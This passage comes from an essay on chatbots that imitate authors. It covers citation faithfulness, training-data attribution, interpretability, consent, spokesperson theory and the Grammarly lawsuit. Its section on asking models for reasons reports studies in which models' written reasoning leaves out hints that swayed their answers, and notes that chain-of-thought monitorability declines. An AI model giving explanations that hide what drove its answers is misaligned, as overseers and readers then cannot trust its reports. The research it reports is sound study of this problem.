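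On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved in this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of the model's claims. On a fourth set, based on web pages, it moved for 2.9%. Three versions of the model that developers had trained to search and answer correctly did no better, presumably because that training rewarded right answers regardless of the citations.

Wallat and colleagues reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, but they did not subtract the cases in which the model would have cited the altered passage anyway. This matters because models cited the altered passage 79% to 90% of the time in one variant of Khan and Bhuyan's test, but the answers had already cited those passages before anyone altered them. The lower figures of 3% to 15% are more trustworthy, though they may miss some cases, because a model could attach a citation after writing the answer and still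 not move it when someone plants four words elsewhere.

Choosing citations by shared words is especially risky with authors who quote their opponents. If Voss once wrote "They tell us a car is a car, whoever drives it" to mock the idea, a model may cite that page as evidence that she believes it.

Whether the model used the passage doesn't matter much for deciding whether Voss holds a view. If page 31 had supported the model's claim, it would be evidence about her views no matter how the model came to cite it. An unfaithful citation matters more for judging the model's next answer. Twenty correct citations might show that the model draws its answers from her essays, or only that it is good at finding a suitable page afterwards. In the second case, they give a reader no reason to trust the twenty-first answer, on a subject she never wrote about.

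Khan and Bhuyan told their models to reply "I don't know" when the passages were not enough to answer the question, and they did so for between 15% and 52% of the questions. With the same instruction, a model of Voss ought to decline the question about taxis. That would be honest, but users could no longer get answers from it about anything new, which is one of the main reasons for building an author model.

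### Searching the training text

A fine-tuned model without retrieval has no passages to cite, so researchers look for the source of an answer in the model's training data. The simplest method is to search that data for identical words. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built a system, described in *OLMoTrace*, that searches all of it.

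OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of a response that also appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the most unusual ones, about one for every 20 tokens of the response, and retrieves up to ten documents containing each one. It then ranks the documents by how closely they relate to the whole conversation. The search covers 4.6 trillion tokens and takes only about 4.5 seconds because it uses an index sorted in advance.

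The results are only moderately relevant. On a scale from 0 to 3, GPT-4o rated the first document 1.82 on average and the first five 1.50. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the output, and that nobody should treat it as a citation supporting the output.

In one OLMoTrace example, OLMo wrote a story in the style of J. R. R. Tolkien that included the words "I'm going on an adventure". OLMoTrace matched those words to fan fiction about hobbits. So even when a phrase from an author model sounds like the author, an imitator may have written the document that contains it.

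Exact matching also fails when a model paraphrases, as the Dennett model mostly did. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a similar problem with computer code. After the researchers changed the names in a program, OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method at finding the source of excerpts longer than 15 tokens, because every changed name broke the match. Outsiders also cannot run such a search on a commercial model whose training data is secret. For the answer about taxis, a search might find "is still a car" in someone else's article about electric vehicles, from which we would learn nothing about Voss.

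Influence functions are a more ambitious method, because they try to identify causes. They estimate how much the model's answer would have changed if the developers had removed one passage from the training data and trained the model again. Retraining a large model once for every passage would be impossibly expensive, so researchers use an approximation:

influence(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here z is a training passage and q is the question with the model's answer. The gradient g(z) lists, for each parameter, how much a small change to that parameter would change the penalty on the passage, and g(q) does the same for the answer. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the penalty on the training text rises as the parameters move. It is far too large to compute for a modern model, so researchers approximate it as well. A positive score means that the answer would have been less probable without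 the passage.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the highest-scoring passages are the ones that taught the model. They chose facts and grammatical patterns they could locate in the training data, then trained one model with the sentences containing them and another without. If only the first model learned a fact or pattern, those sentences must have taught it, and a good method should pick them out. The passages the methods picked were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern itself.

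These were small models of an old type. Sindlinger and colleagues also describe earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents that supported a fact were among the 500 most influential only 30% to 55% of the time. Few readers would go through 500 documents to check one sentence, and those who did would often find no document that supported it.

Removing one passage at a time can also be misleading when an author says the same thing often. Take the earlier example of an author who affirmed a claim in 30 passages and denied it in 5, so that a model answers "yes" with a probability of 30/35, or 85.7%. Removing one affirming passage lowers the probability to 29/34, or 85.3%, while removing one denial raises it to 30/34, or 88.2%.

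Each denial therefore has about six times as much effect as each affirmation, so a list of passages ranked by effect would begin with the five that contradict the answer. We could list only the 30 passages that favour the answer, but each would have the same tiny score, even though together they determine the answer.

Different methods also disagree. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 ways of ranking training documents on seven fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, similarity of meaning between texts, or shared words. Methods of the same kind agreed moderately well, but methods of different kinds agreed little, and Schoenegger and Roth conclude that they measure different things. Someone who asks which of Voss's essays produced an answer could therefore get several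 different lists, and it isn't clear which one to believe.

The builder of an author model has a better option, because fine-tuning on one person's work takes little enough compute to repeat. The builder can leave out the 1998 essay, train the model again and ask the same question. If the new answer is to let the taxis in, the essay caused the original answer, "Keep them out". This would be good evidence about the model, but it would not show that Voss wants the taxis kept out, because the original answer could have misrepresented the essay.

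### Looking inside the network

Since Strasser and colleagues warned in 2022 that language models are hard to interpret, researchers have learned much more about what happens inside them. Anthropic's interpretability researchers (2025) say they usually work in two steps. They first identify features, the building blocks of the model's computation that people can understand, and then work out how those features interact to produce an output.

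Some features concern character traits, such as malice, flattery and a tendency to invent facts, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues studied in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A model's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers. To study malice, the researchers had a model answer the same questions, first with instructions to be malicious and then with instructions not to be. They averaged its internal states over each set of answers and subtracted the second average from the first. The difference is a "persona vector". Adding it to the internal state while the model writes makes the answers more malicious, and subtracting it makes them less so. Measuring how strongly the vector is present also helps predict how the model will behave.

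A builder could presumably make a Voss vector in the same way, by comparing answers written as Voss with answers written as nobody in particular. But the vector would combine everything that distinguishes the two sets, including her sarcasm, short sentences and favourite subjects as well as her opinions. If adding it made the model more like Voss, we might not know which of these had changed.

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) created a single vector that produced four different behaviours when added at four different strengths, and found two vectors that each produced their own behaviour but together produced an unrelated third one. Hewitt made these vectors with a computer search designed to produce odd effects, so ordinary vectors may be more predictable. Still, a vector that makes a model sound like Voss at one strength could do something else at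 another.

Other researchers study neurons, the individual units of a network, which each produce a single number. A famous neuron in an early image-recognition model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in October 2026 that these researchers had misread such cases. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, have one main job if positive and negative activity are counted separately, and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis.

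Two studies from November support the general idea. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Using only a description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. This accuracy is impressive, but the comparison was with random text, which is easy to tell apart. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

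*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, quotes two sceptics of Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

The number of neurons is also a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons a model needs for each token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. Even if each neuron had a clear description, nobody could read 286,000 descriptions to understand one word of an answer about taxis.

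A neuron can respond to an author, or help a model name one, without containing anything about the author's views. Cammarata mentions a neuron for Donald Trump, which also responds weakly to "MAGA" hats and people connected with him. Its activation indicates that a text concerns Trump, but not what he thinks. Shone and Dunlap describe one that helps a model produce the name "John", both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper.

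The best example so far of an internal record of someone's beliefs is the one Andreas found in a network trained on an artificial encyclopedia. Andreas invented the encyclopedia's authors, though, and a real author's opinion is probably harder to locate. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get even a simple fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons are generally related to the fact. Voss's view that cities should admit driverless taxis only if the taxis never park is more complicated, and a model's representation of it would probably involve many concepts.

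Even if someone found a neuron that meant "Voss would keep driverless taxis out", it would record what the model predicts about her, and that prediction would be wrong. Finding the model's prediction could still help explain its answer. If the model internally predicted that Voss would let the taxis in but answered that she would keep them out, something else must have affected the answer, perhaps the assistant's training or the wording of the question.

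A builder can also compare a model before and after fine-tuning. In *Using Neurons For Safety Applications*, the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap (2026) made this comparison neuron by neuron, which helped them find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had from the original training. For a model of Voss, such a comparison might show that fine-tuning on her essays had strengthened concepts related to parking, or merely to disliking cars. That would explain a lot about the answer, but a reader would still have to know the essays to see that parking was what mattered to her.

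### Asking the model for its reasons

The easiest check is to ask the model to explain its answer. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and almost any chatbot will give reasons afterwards. Two 2025 studies from Anthropic show why these explanations may not describe how the model reached its answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues examined how a version of Claude added 36 and 59. Some features approximated the total, while others computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. That method is correct, but it was not the one the researchers had seen the model use. The model had learned both to add and to explain addition as people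 do, and nothing in its training had required the two to match.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believed the answer was A. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had very probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more honest. Newer models have replaced both, and their percentages may differ.

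With an author model, the reader's question may contain the hint. A reader who writes "Surely Voss wouldn't want robot taxis in her squares?" has suggested an answer, and the model may agree and then find reasons in the 1998 essay. The reader can check for this by asking again in a new conversation with the opposite suggestion. If the answer changes, the wording was responsible, regardless of the explanation the model gave.

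Newer models may leave more of their reasoning unwritten. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models get better at reasoning without writing anything down as their perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and is the exponential of its average penalty per token. Some changes to model design also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains.

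Wang, Low and colleagues call these measures imperfect, but conclude that written reasoning will become less informative about models as they become more capable. To reach the right answer, an older model might have needed to write that Voss objects to parking and that taxis needn't park. A newer one may reach it without writing either step, and any reasons it gives could be for the reader's benefit.

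The model of Voss might explain its answer like this: "Voss wanted cars out of city centres. A driverless taxi is a car. She would therefore want driverless taxis out." We can't tell whether these steps produced the answer, but we can check each of them. Voss wrote about private cars, and her reason for excluding them doesn't apply to a taxi that never parks, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

The explanation is therefore more useful for judging the answer than for understanding the model. It makes claims about Voss's essays that are right or wrong regardless of what happened inside the network. A list of active neurons would be a more reliable guide to the computation, but it would make the mistake much harder for a reader to find.

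### Why the model said it and whether the author holds it

An answer can misrepresent an author even if it comes from her work, and it can match her opinion even if it doesn't. The table gives an example of each combination for the model of Voss.

| | Voss holds the view | Voss does not hold the view |
|---|---|---|
| The answer comes from her essays | Let driverless taxis in if they never park | Keep driverless taxis out, because cars take up space |
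| The answer comes from other text | Children should be able to walk to school safely | Let driverless taxis wait at the kerb, because they cause fewer accidents |

When Voss has written on a subject, a reader can compare the model's answer with what she wrote, without knowing how the model produced it. If she is alive and willing, the reader can also ask her. In either case, an explanation of the model adds little, though a builder may need one to fix the model if the answer is wrong.

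If she never addressed a subject, the reader has no page to compare with the answer, so where the answer came from matters much more. A prediction based on her reasons about parking is more likely to be right than one based on what most people say about taxis. The reader still has to check whether the conclusion follows from what she wrote and whether anything else she wrote counts against it, because the model also started from her essays when it got the answer wrong.

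When the author is dead, this is often the best we can do. Suppose Voss died in 2010. A perfect method of attribution could prove that the answer came from page 31, and a perfect method of interpretation could describe every step from that page to "Keep them out". We would then know exactly how the model came to ignore the word "parked", but we would still have to read page 31 to learn that Voss wrote it.

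### Human interpreters are opaque too

Someone might object that these demands are unfair. We accept what scholars say about Dennett without examining their neurons, and nobody can trace a scholar's opinion back to the books that caused it. People's explanations of themselves are also unreliable. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. A scholar may likewise be wrong about why one reading of Dennett seems better than another.

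The usual reply is that scholars give reasons that others can check against the text. A scholar who says that Dennett thought chess computers have beliefs can point to "True Believers", and a critic can read that essay and disagree. The critic doesn't need to know whether the scholar formed this opinion by reading the essay or heard it from a teacher, because how the scholar arrived at it has little bearing on the argument.

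This is a good defence of scholars, but models can give reasons too. When the Dennett model gave his rejection of phenomenology as the reason he would deny that AI could be conscious, Strasser and colleagues could assess that reason as they would a student's, without looking inside GPT-3.

Opacity is therefore a weak reason for trusting a scholar more than a model, and consistency is a better one. A scholar will usually explain a reading the same way from one day to the next and accept what follows from it. The Dennett model produced conflicting answers to the same question, each with its own reasons. Readers can test a current model for the same fault. If the answer is that Voss objects to cars because they take up space at the kerb, they can ask what she would think of delivery vans that stop for an hour, or a tram that never leaves its track. If the new answers don't fit the stated reason,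 the first answer probably didn't depend on it. The same test applies to scholars, who could also fail it, and a good model could pass.

Scholars also publish their readings for people who know the texts. A reviewer who has read Voss's essay will notice that "parked" is missing, and the correction will help the next reader. An author model may answer a thousand different people in a day, many of whom use it because they haven't read the essays. Every answer may come with a page number and a clear explanation, but people can use these to find a mistake only if they check the book.

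## Who authorises and answers for the words

Neither a model nor a person can speak for Clara Voss without her authority, however accurately they predict her answers. Suppose her brother knows exactly what she thinks about driverless taxis and tells the city council. If she changes her mind the next morning, she owes nobody a correction, because her brother can't commit her to a position as a spokesperson could.

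### What makes someone a spokesperson

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* (2020) is about asserting something through someone else. On Ludwig's account, "spokesperson" is a role that people assign, like "referee". When a press secretary announces a policy in that role, the words commit the president much as if the president had said them. The press secretary needn't believe them, and may have only just learned of the policy. A journalist who predicted the policy a week earlier understood the president better, but the prediction didn't commit the president to anything.

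In *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman separated three roles that a single speaker usually combines. The animator produces the sounds or marks, the author chooses the words, and the principal is the person whose position the words express. Since "author" in this report means a writer like Voss, "composer" is a clearer name for the person who chooses the words.

| | Animator | Composer | Principal |
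|---|---|---|---|
| Voss reads her essay aloud | Voss | Voss | Voss |
| A president reads a speech | The president | A speechwriter | The president |
| A press secretary answers questions | The press secretary | The press secretary | The president |
| A model answers as Voss without her agreement | Software | The language model | Not Voss |

A machine can compose words without being the one who answers for them. Philip Nickel made this point in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013), arguing that programs can compose original messages and simulate much of what human speakers do. This leaves open who is responsible for the messages, which law or convention can settle by assigning responsibility to someone other than the program. If a bank's software sends a customer a letter offering a loan at 4%, the bank has made the offer, although no employee wrote the letter. So a model wouldn't need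 a mind to speak for Voss, but she would have to accept its words as hers.

Political theorists have asked the same question about members of parliament. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin examined two rival views of what makes someone a representative. One, which goes back to Thomas Hobbes, is that others have authorised the person to act for them. The other is that the person must answer to them afterwards. Pitkin found both incomplete, because they cover how representation begins and ends but not what a representative should do in between. She also distinguished acting for people from resembling them, as a portrait resembles its sitter, and nearly all tests of author models measure resemblance.

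We can draw three conditions from this work. Voss must have authorised the model to speak for her. The authorisation must be limited to certain matters, just as a lawyer who may settle her dispute with a publisher may not announce her religion. And she must answer for what the model says within those limits, which is only fair if she can find out what it has said and disown what she rejects.

A remit matters more for a model than for a lawyer, because a lawyer will usually recognise a question outside the job, while a chatbot will answer almost anything unless its builders prevent it. The right to disown statements also needs a limit. If Voss could retroactively disown any answer that became inconvenient, she wouldn't be answering for any of them. Other people should be able to rely on an answer until she corrects it, as with a human agent's mistakes.

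### Whether a model can assert anything

Many philosophers would say that a language model can't be a spokesperson because it can't assert anything. William Alston (2000), in *Illocutionary Acts and Sentence Meaning*, held that asserting something includes taking responsibility for its truth, so that others may reproach you if it is false. A chatbot can write "I promise to help you paint your house", but it has put itself under no obligation, and it would be absurd to feel let down when it doesn't help. Likewise, if it writes "Rotterdam is the capital of the Netherlands", nobody can demand a meaningful apology from it for the error. We can also explain the sentence by token probabilities, without mentioning a belief or an intention.

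This is a strong argument against treating the model as the principal, but a much weaker one against treating it as a means for someone else to make an assertion. The bank's software doesn't take responsibility for the loan either, and the customer still has an offer. If Voss agreed to stand behind a model's answers about parking, the model's lack of intentions wouldn't release her.

But the argument does identify safeguards that Voss would have to replace. A human spokesperson can refuse to repeat a falsehood, ask for instructions, or be fired for exceeding them. With a model, its builders have to provide these safeguards. They would have to be accountable to Voss for the model, and she would be accountable to the public for what it told people.

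### Meaning from the library

If a language model has no intentions, we might wonder how its sentences mean anything. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine one answer, which they call "bibliotechnism" and develop from the work of the psychologist Alison Gopnik. On this view, language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, but they pass on the meaning of what people have already written, as libraries and printing presses do.

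If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier and gets copied, the copy still refers to Shakespeare, although no one meant to make it. The copied words have what Lederman and Mahowald call derivative meaning, because a causal chain connects them to words that a person wrote.

Language models also write sentences that nobody has written before, so the view has to explain more than copying. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a simple program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. The words get their meaning from earlier uses, and the sentence keeps the structure of the original. Large models do something subtler, but their output also depends on intelligible training text, since a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

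Bibliotechnism is an attractive account of an author model because it explains how Voss's essays could give meaning to sentences she never wrote. But the Plato example also shows that a new sentence can take its meaning from earlier writing without inheriting anyone's commitment. The person who wrote the sentence about Shakespeare isn't to blame for the mistake about Plato. Likewise, every word of "Keep driverless taxis out" could come from Voss's essays without her having asserted the sentence. We can use a library to find out what she asserted because it keeps her sentences whole.

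Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnism faces a harder problem, which they call novel reference. They asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure, invent a new name for them and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who joined the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from earlier texts if none of them used it for him. An even harder case would be a model that draws a new picture with keyboard characters, names its parts and then describes them, because the parts didn't exist before the model drew them.

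Perhaps some person supplies the missing intention. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

| Who might supply the intention | Why this may not work |
|---|---|
| The raters in post-training | Models that never had this training probably use new names just as meaningfully |
| The developers | Another team could build the same model only to measure the probability of sentences |
| The user who writes the prompt | A random process could produce the same prompt |
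| The reader | Readers can also find information in things that have no linguistic meaning |

Lederman and Mahowald consider the reader the most promising candidate, but they object with the example of a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounds like "rain". We could learn about the weather from the frog, but it wouldn't have told us anything. They acknowledge that a better reader-based theory might escape this objection.

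New names would be easy to explain if models had beliefs and intentions of their own. According to interpretationism, a family of views that includes Dennett's intentional stance, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if they explain its behaviour well. They explain it well if they let us predict it accurately across many situations without too much work. Unlike an apple's "desire" to fall, a friend's desire for coffee meets this standard, since we can predict that it will fade after three cups. Lederman and Mahowald argue that an interpretationist already has reason to credit language models with beliefs and intentions, which need not involve consciousness.

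This is a serious challenge to the claim that models assert nothing, though it depends on a disputed theory of mind. It does little to show that a model speaks for an author. Like Voss's brother, a model with beliefs about her would be well informed but would have no authority to speak for her. It might not even have stable beliefs about her. The Dennett model gave conflicting answers to one question about conscious AI, and nobody could have predicted them well by assuming it held a single belief.

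New names also create a practical problem for author models. Suppose the model of Voss calls taxis that wait between fares "kerb squatters". The phrase may be clear, witty and useful, and readers may soon quote it as hers.

### Replicas as extensions of a person

Karpus and Strasser argue more boldly that a good enough digital replica could be an extension of the person, which would make it far closer to the author than a spokesperson is. They start from the philosopher Derek Parfit's thought experiment about a teleporter that destroys your body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Parfit thought this would be about as good as ordinary survival, because your memories, beliefs, desires and intentions would continue.

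If the teleporter makes mistakes, it might change your favourite ice cream or turn an astrophysicist into someone who thinks the Earth is flat. Enough changes would produce a different person, but no single change marks the boundary. Karpus and Strasser conclude that a person's continued existence is a matter of degree and depends on how many psychological connections remain.

A chatbot could have some of these connections if a person's beliefs and desires shaped what it wrote. On this view, a "sliver" of the person would exist in the chatbot if such connections don't require consciousness. If they do, the chatbot could still pass the person's beliefs on to living readers who sincerely adopt them. Books do this too, but they present the author's own words, while a chatbot does some of the interpreting before the reader sees anything.

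Karpus and Strasser ask whether their conclusions are "bonkers". If writing a book can extend part of a person into its readers, parts of Jesus and Muhammad may still exist in their followers. Karpus and Strasser say we could reject one of the premises for this reason, or accept the result and insist that a sliver of a person isn't a whole person.

This account's main strength is that it explains why the source of a replica matters. A model that depends on Voss's convictions has a closer relation to her than one that learned only her sarcasm, even if their answers are identical. It also gives her a stronger reason to demand a say in how people use records of her thoughts.

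But a close psychological connection to Voss doesn't give anyone the authority to make commitments for her. Her daughter may have learned all her opinions from Voss and hold them sincerely, but she still can't sign her mother's contracts. Karpus and Strasser recognise much of this difficulty. They would hold people responsible for what their replicas produce at least when those people explicitly consented to the replicas, and they call it "rather repugnant" to blame someone for a replica made without permission. They also expect replicas to say things very different from what the original person would have said. So whether Voss answers for the words still depends on her consent, which their theory of persons doesn't supply.

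### A draft that the author signs

The easiest case is a model that writes a draft for the author to read, correct and publish. In 2023 Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues described AUTOGEN, a set of models they made by fine-tuning GPT-3 on a few authors' academic writing. These models wrote better academic prose than the original GPT-3, and the researchers suggested using them to improve papers and generate ideas.

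One critic replied that readers themselves supply any coherence or new ideas they find in such text, because no one was trying to communicate anything. Readers normally assume that a writer believes what a text says and intends its parts to fit together. That assumption is false for generated text, so readers who make it may overlook falsehoods and contradictions they would otherwise notice.

This is a good warning about reading drafts, but it doesn't rule out publishing them. As in Ruyant's account, generated words become a statement once a person takes responsibility for them. A printed card with the words "You can do it!" encourages nobody until a friend signs and sends it. An author who checks and publishes a draft has likewise authorised that particular text, and can defend or retract it later.

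The critic's worry then applies to the author when she reads the draft. A draft in your own style, about your own subject, is easy to mistake for something you have already thought through. If Voss signs it after a quick look, she is still responsible for any errors in it, but her signature is poor evidence that she considered its claims.

### A replica made with consent

John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, recorded 30 hours of commentary on Henry David Thoreau's *Walden* for Rebind, a company whose chatbot draws on the recordings to discuss the book with readers. As Kaag explained in Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026), Rebind has a contract for the commentary, uses it word for word and credits it. The chatbot can still choose a passage that doesn't fit the question, but it quotes what Kaag said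 about *Walden*, so his consent covers words he already knows.

Consent to a replica that composes new answers covers a lot. Binker Cosen (2026), in *Illusions of Control*, points out that creating one is a single, limited act, but it can lead to an endless stream of statements, including some on subjects the person never addressed. Binker Cosen, a lawyer, demonstrated such a replica during a talk on deepfakes by arranging for a phone call to interrupt the talk and letting the replica take over. Binker Cosen argues that many of these tools are useful, but that control passes over time from the person to the company that hosts the replica.

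An author can limit how such a model is used. Dennett agreed to his on the condition that no third party would have access to it and that it wouldn't outlive him. Karpus and Strasser report that its makers deleted it after his death.

Permission to build a replica may also not include permission to speak for the author. A politician who authorises a biography gives the biographer interviews and access to letters, but doesn't assert every sentence in the book. Peter Singer helped to develop the chatbot that answers as him, but that doesn't commit him to each of its answers. Unless an author has said otherwise, consent is better understood as permission to imitate. The answers would become the author's own only if the author agreed to stand behind them, and few people would sensibly do so for answers they haven't seen.

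American laws on digital replicas offer authors little help. Binker Cosen quotes New York's definition, which covers a simulation of someone's "voice or likeness" so close that an ordinary person couldn't readily tell it from the real one. California and Illinois also emphasise realism. Lawmakers had fake recordings and videos in mind, but a chatbot that answers as Voss in plain text imitates neither her face nor the sound of her voice. Older laws on the commercial use of names may fit this case better.

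### Grammarly's Expert Review

The best-known test of that older law concerns Grammarly, a program that checks spelling and grammar. Its Expert Review feature began in August 2025, according to a summary of the lawsuit, *Grammarly Lawsuit Alleges Software Uses Names of Journalists, Authors for ‘Expert Review’*. The feature was part of a $12-a-month subscription. When subscribers pasted in a piece of writing, the software picked "experts" on the subject and displayed suggestions under their names. These included Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the late feminist writer bell hooks. Nobody appears to have asked any of them for permission.

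Wired reported on Grammarly's feature on 4 March 2026, and a writer at The Verge then found it giving advice under their boss's name. Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* collects the coverage. The investigative journalist Julia Angwin learned from an article that Grammarly was using her name. One suggestion under her name was "Lead with personal stakes to boost immediacy." Angwin called the product "a deepfake of my mind".

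On 11 March Shishir Mehrotra, the chief executive of Grammarly's parent company, Superhuman, announced that the company was disabling the feature. Angwin sued the same day, on behalf of herself and everyone in the United States whose name the company had used without consent. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026) accuses Superhuman of misappropriating the names and identities of hundreds of people. Mehrotra told Times Higher Education that the announcement had come before the lawsuit and that very few people had used the feature. He apologised for the feature but said the legal claims had no merit.

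Angwin relies on the right of publicity, under which companies need a person's consent to use their name for commercial purposes. New York's law is about a century old, and she counts at least 25 states with similar ones. Her claim is about the use of her name, so it doesn't depend on whether the advice was bad. But she also says in the complaint that bad advice could harm her, because a student who followed it and got a poor grade might blame her.

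Expert Review met none of the three conditions for a spokesperson. Angwin hadn't authorised it, nothing limited what it could attribute to her, and she had no practical way to find and disown the comments. Kaitlyn Tiffany, a writer at The Atlantic, pasted in article after article to try to get it to produce an AI version of her, but never found out whether one existed. A reader of Language Log noted that Grammarly had at first let people opt out, although they couldn't check whether it was using their names.

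Grammarly's best defence is that it never said the experts took part. It described the suggestions as "inspired by" their work, and a disclaimer denied any affiliation or endorsement. Another reader of Language Log, J. W. Brewer, argued that people conventionally understand "inspired by" to mean that the named person didn't authorise something. Brewer added that a company should be free to sell software that applies the rules in Strunk and White's style guide without paying their heirs.

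The comparison with Strunk and White is a good one, but it supports Grammarly's defence less than it seems to. Anyone can apply a published rule and cite the book it comes from, whereas Grammarly put Angwin's name on comments she had never made about writing she had never read. Kaag called the defence "garbage" and said the company had used scholars' names to make AI feedback seem more credible. The names presumably added something, or the feature would not have needed them.

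Whether Superhuman broke the law is a separate question for a court. Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists the case before Judge John G. Koeltl in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. Superhuman says it is redesigning the feature to give experts "real control over how they want to be represented".

### ChatGPT's refusals to copy a style

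OpenAI went further than the right of publicity requires, but on the separate matter of imitating an author's style. In July 2026 Ars Technica noticed that ChatGPT had begun to refuse requests to write like particular authors. In *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author*, Keverenge (2026) describes a user asking for an opening scene in the style of Stephen King. ChatGPT declined to copy King's "exact style or closely imitate his distinctive voice" and offered an original piece with "small-town dread" instead. It also refused to rewrite the opening of the *Odyssey* in his style. Moon (2026), in *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles*, and Hajdari (2026) both report that the refusals cover living and dead writers.

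OpenAI didn't announce the change or answer Ars Technica's questions. The Next Web (2026) notes that the company's published rules for its models, last issued in December, contained no such rule for text, although its image generator DALL·E 3 already refused to copy living artists. OpenAI faces several copyright lawsuits, which may explain the change.

These refusals concern style, and none of the reports describes ChatGPT refusing to say what an author thinks. Applied to Voss, the rule would block "A car with nobody in it is still a car. Send it home." A user could still ask whether she would admit driverless taxis and get the wrong answer in ChatGPT's usual polite prose. The rule may protect her livelihood, since she sells her writing. It protects her opinions only indirectly, because readers are less likely to take a bland paragraph for her own words.

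### Authors who have died

A dead author can't authorise a model, narrow its remit or disown an answer. Some authors may leave instructions, and families or estates may grant licences. Karpus and Strasser discuss a proposal by the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm that the wishes of the dead and their representatives should carry less weight as time passes, much as copyright expires. Karpus and Strasser think the dead may have a stronger claim if replicas extend a person. They suggest that Amy Winehouse and the members of Nirvana might even have had grounds to claim ownership of the "new" songs that people have made by using AI to imitate their styles.

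An estate's permission can make a model lawful and spare a family distress, but it can't turn the model's output into new statements by the author. Suppose Voss died in 2010 and her daughter licensed a model of her. If the model generates a statement that Voss supports the council's taxi scheme, the daughter may vouch for it as a prediction about her mother, but she can't make it her mother's decision.

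Voss could have tried to arrange this herself, by writing in her will that she accepts all of the model's answers. But unlike someone who leaves a letter with a lawyer to be read after their death, she wouldn't know what she was accepting. The model would answer questions that didn't yet exist, and she could never withdraw an answer. Even in much simpler arrangements, an agent's ordinary legal authority to act for someone normally ends when that person dies. A model of a dead author is therefore better understood as an interpretation, for which living people have to answer.

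### What Kant would have thought

Scholars write about what Immanuel Kant would have thought of organ sales or self-driving cars without his permission. If that is acceptable, it may seem unfair to require the builders of a model to get permission.

A scholar who writes that Kant would have condemned organ sales doesn't need his permission, because the scholar is making a claim about Kant, not speaking for him. If the claim is wrong, reviewers will criticise the scholar, who can defend it or take it back, and Kant's commitments don't change. If the scholar published "I condemn organ sales" as a newly discovered letter by Kant, the letter would be a forgery, even if Kant would have agreed with every word. An actor who plays Kant may use the first person, because the audience knows it is watching a play.

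A model can also answer in the third person: "Voss would probably admit driverless taxis that never park, because her objection in 1998 was to parked cars." This needs no authority from Voss, and it gives a reason that the reader can check. Changing "I" to "she" removes the impersonation, but someone still has to answer for the prediction, as the scholar does. The company that offers the model could accept that responsibility, as could a user who repeats the answer under their own name. If the company disclaims its model's answers and the user only passes them on, nobody answers for the claim about Voss, and she may be the only person with a reason to correct it.

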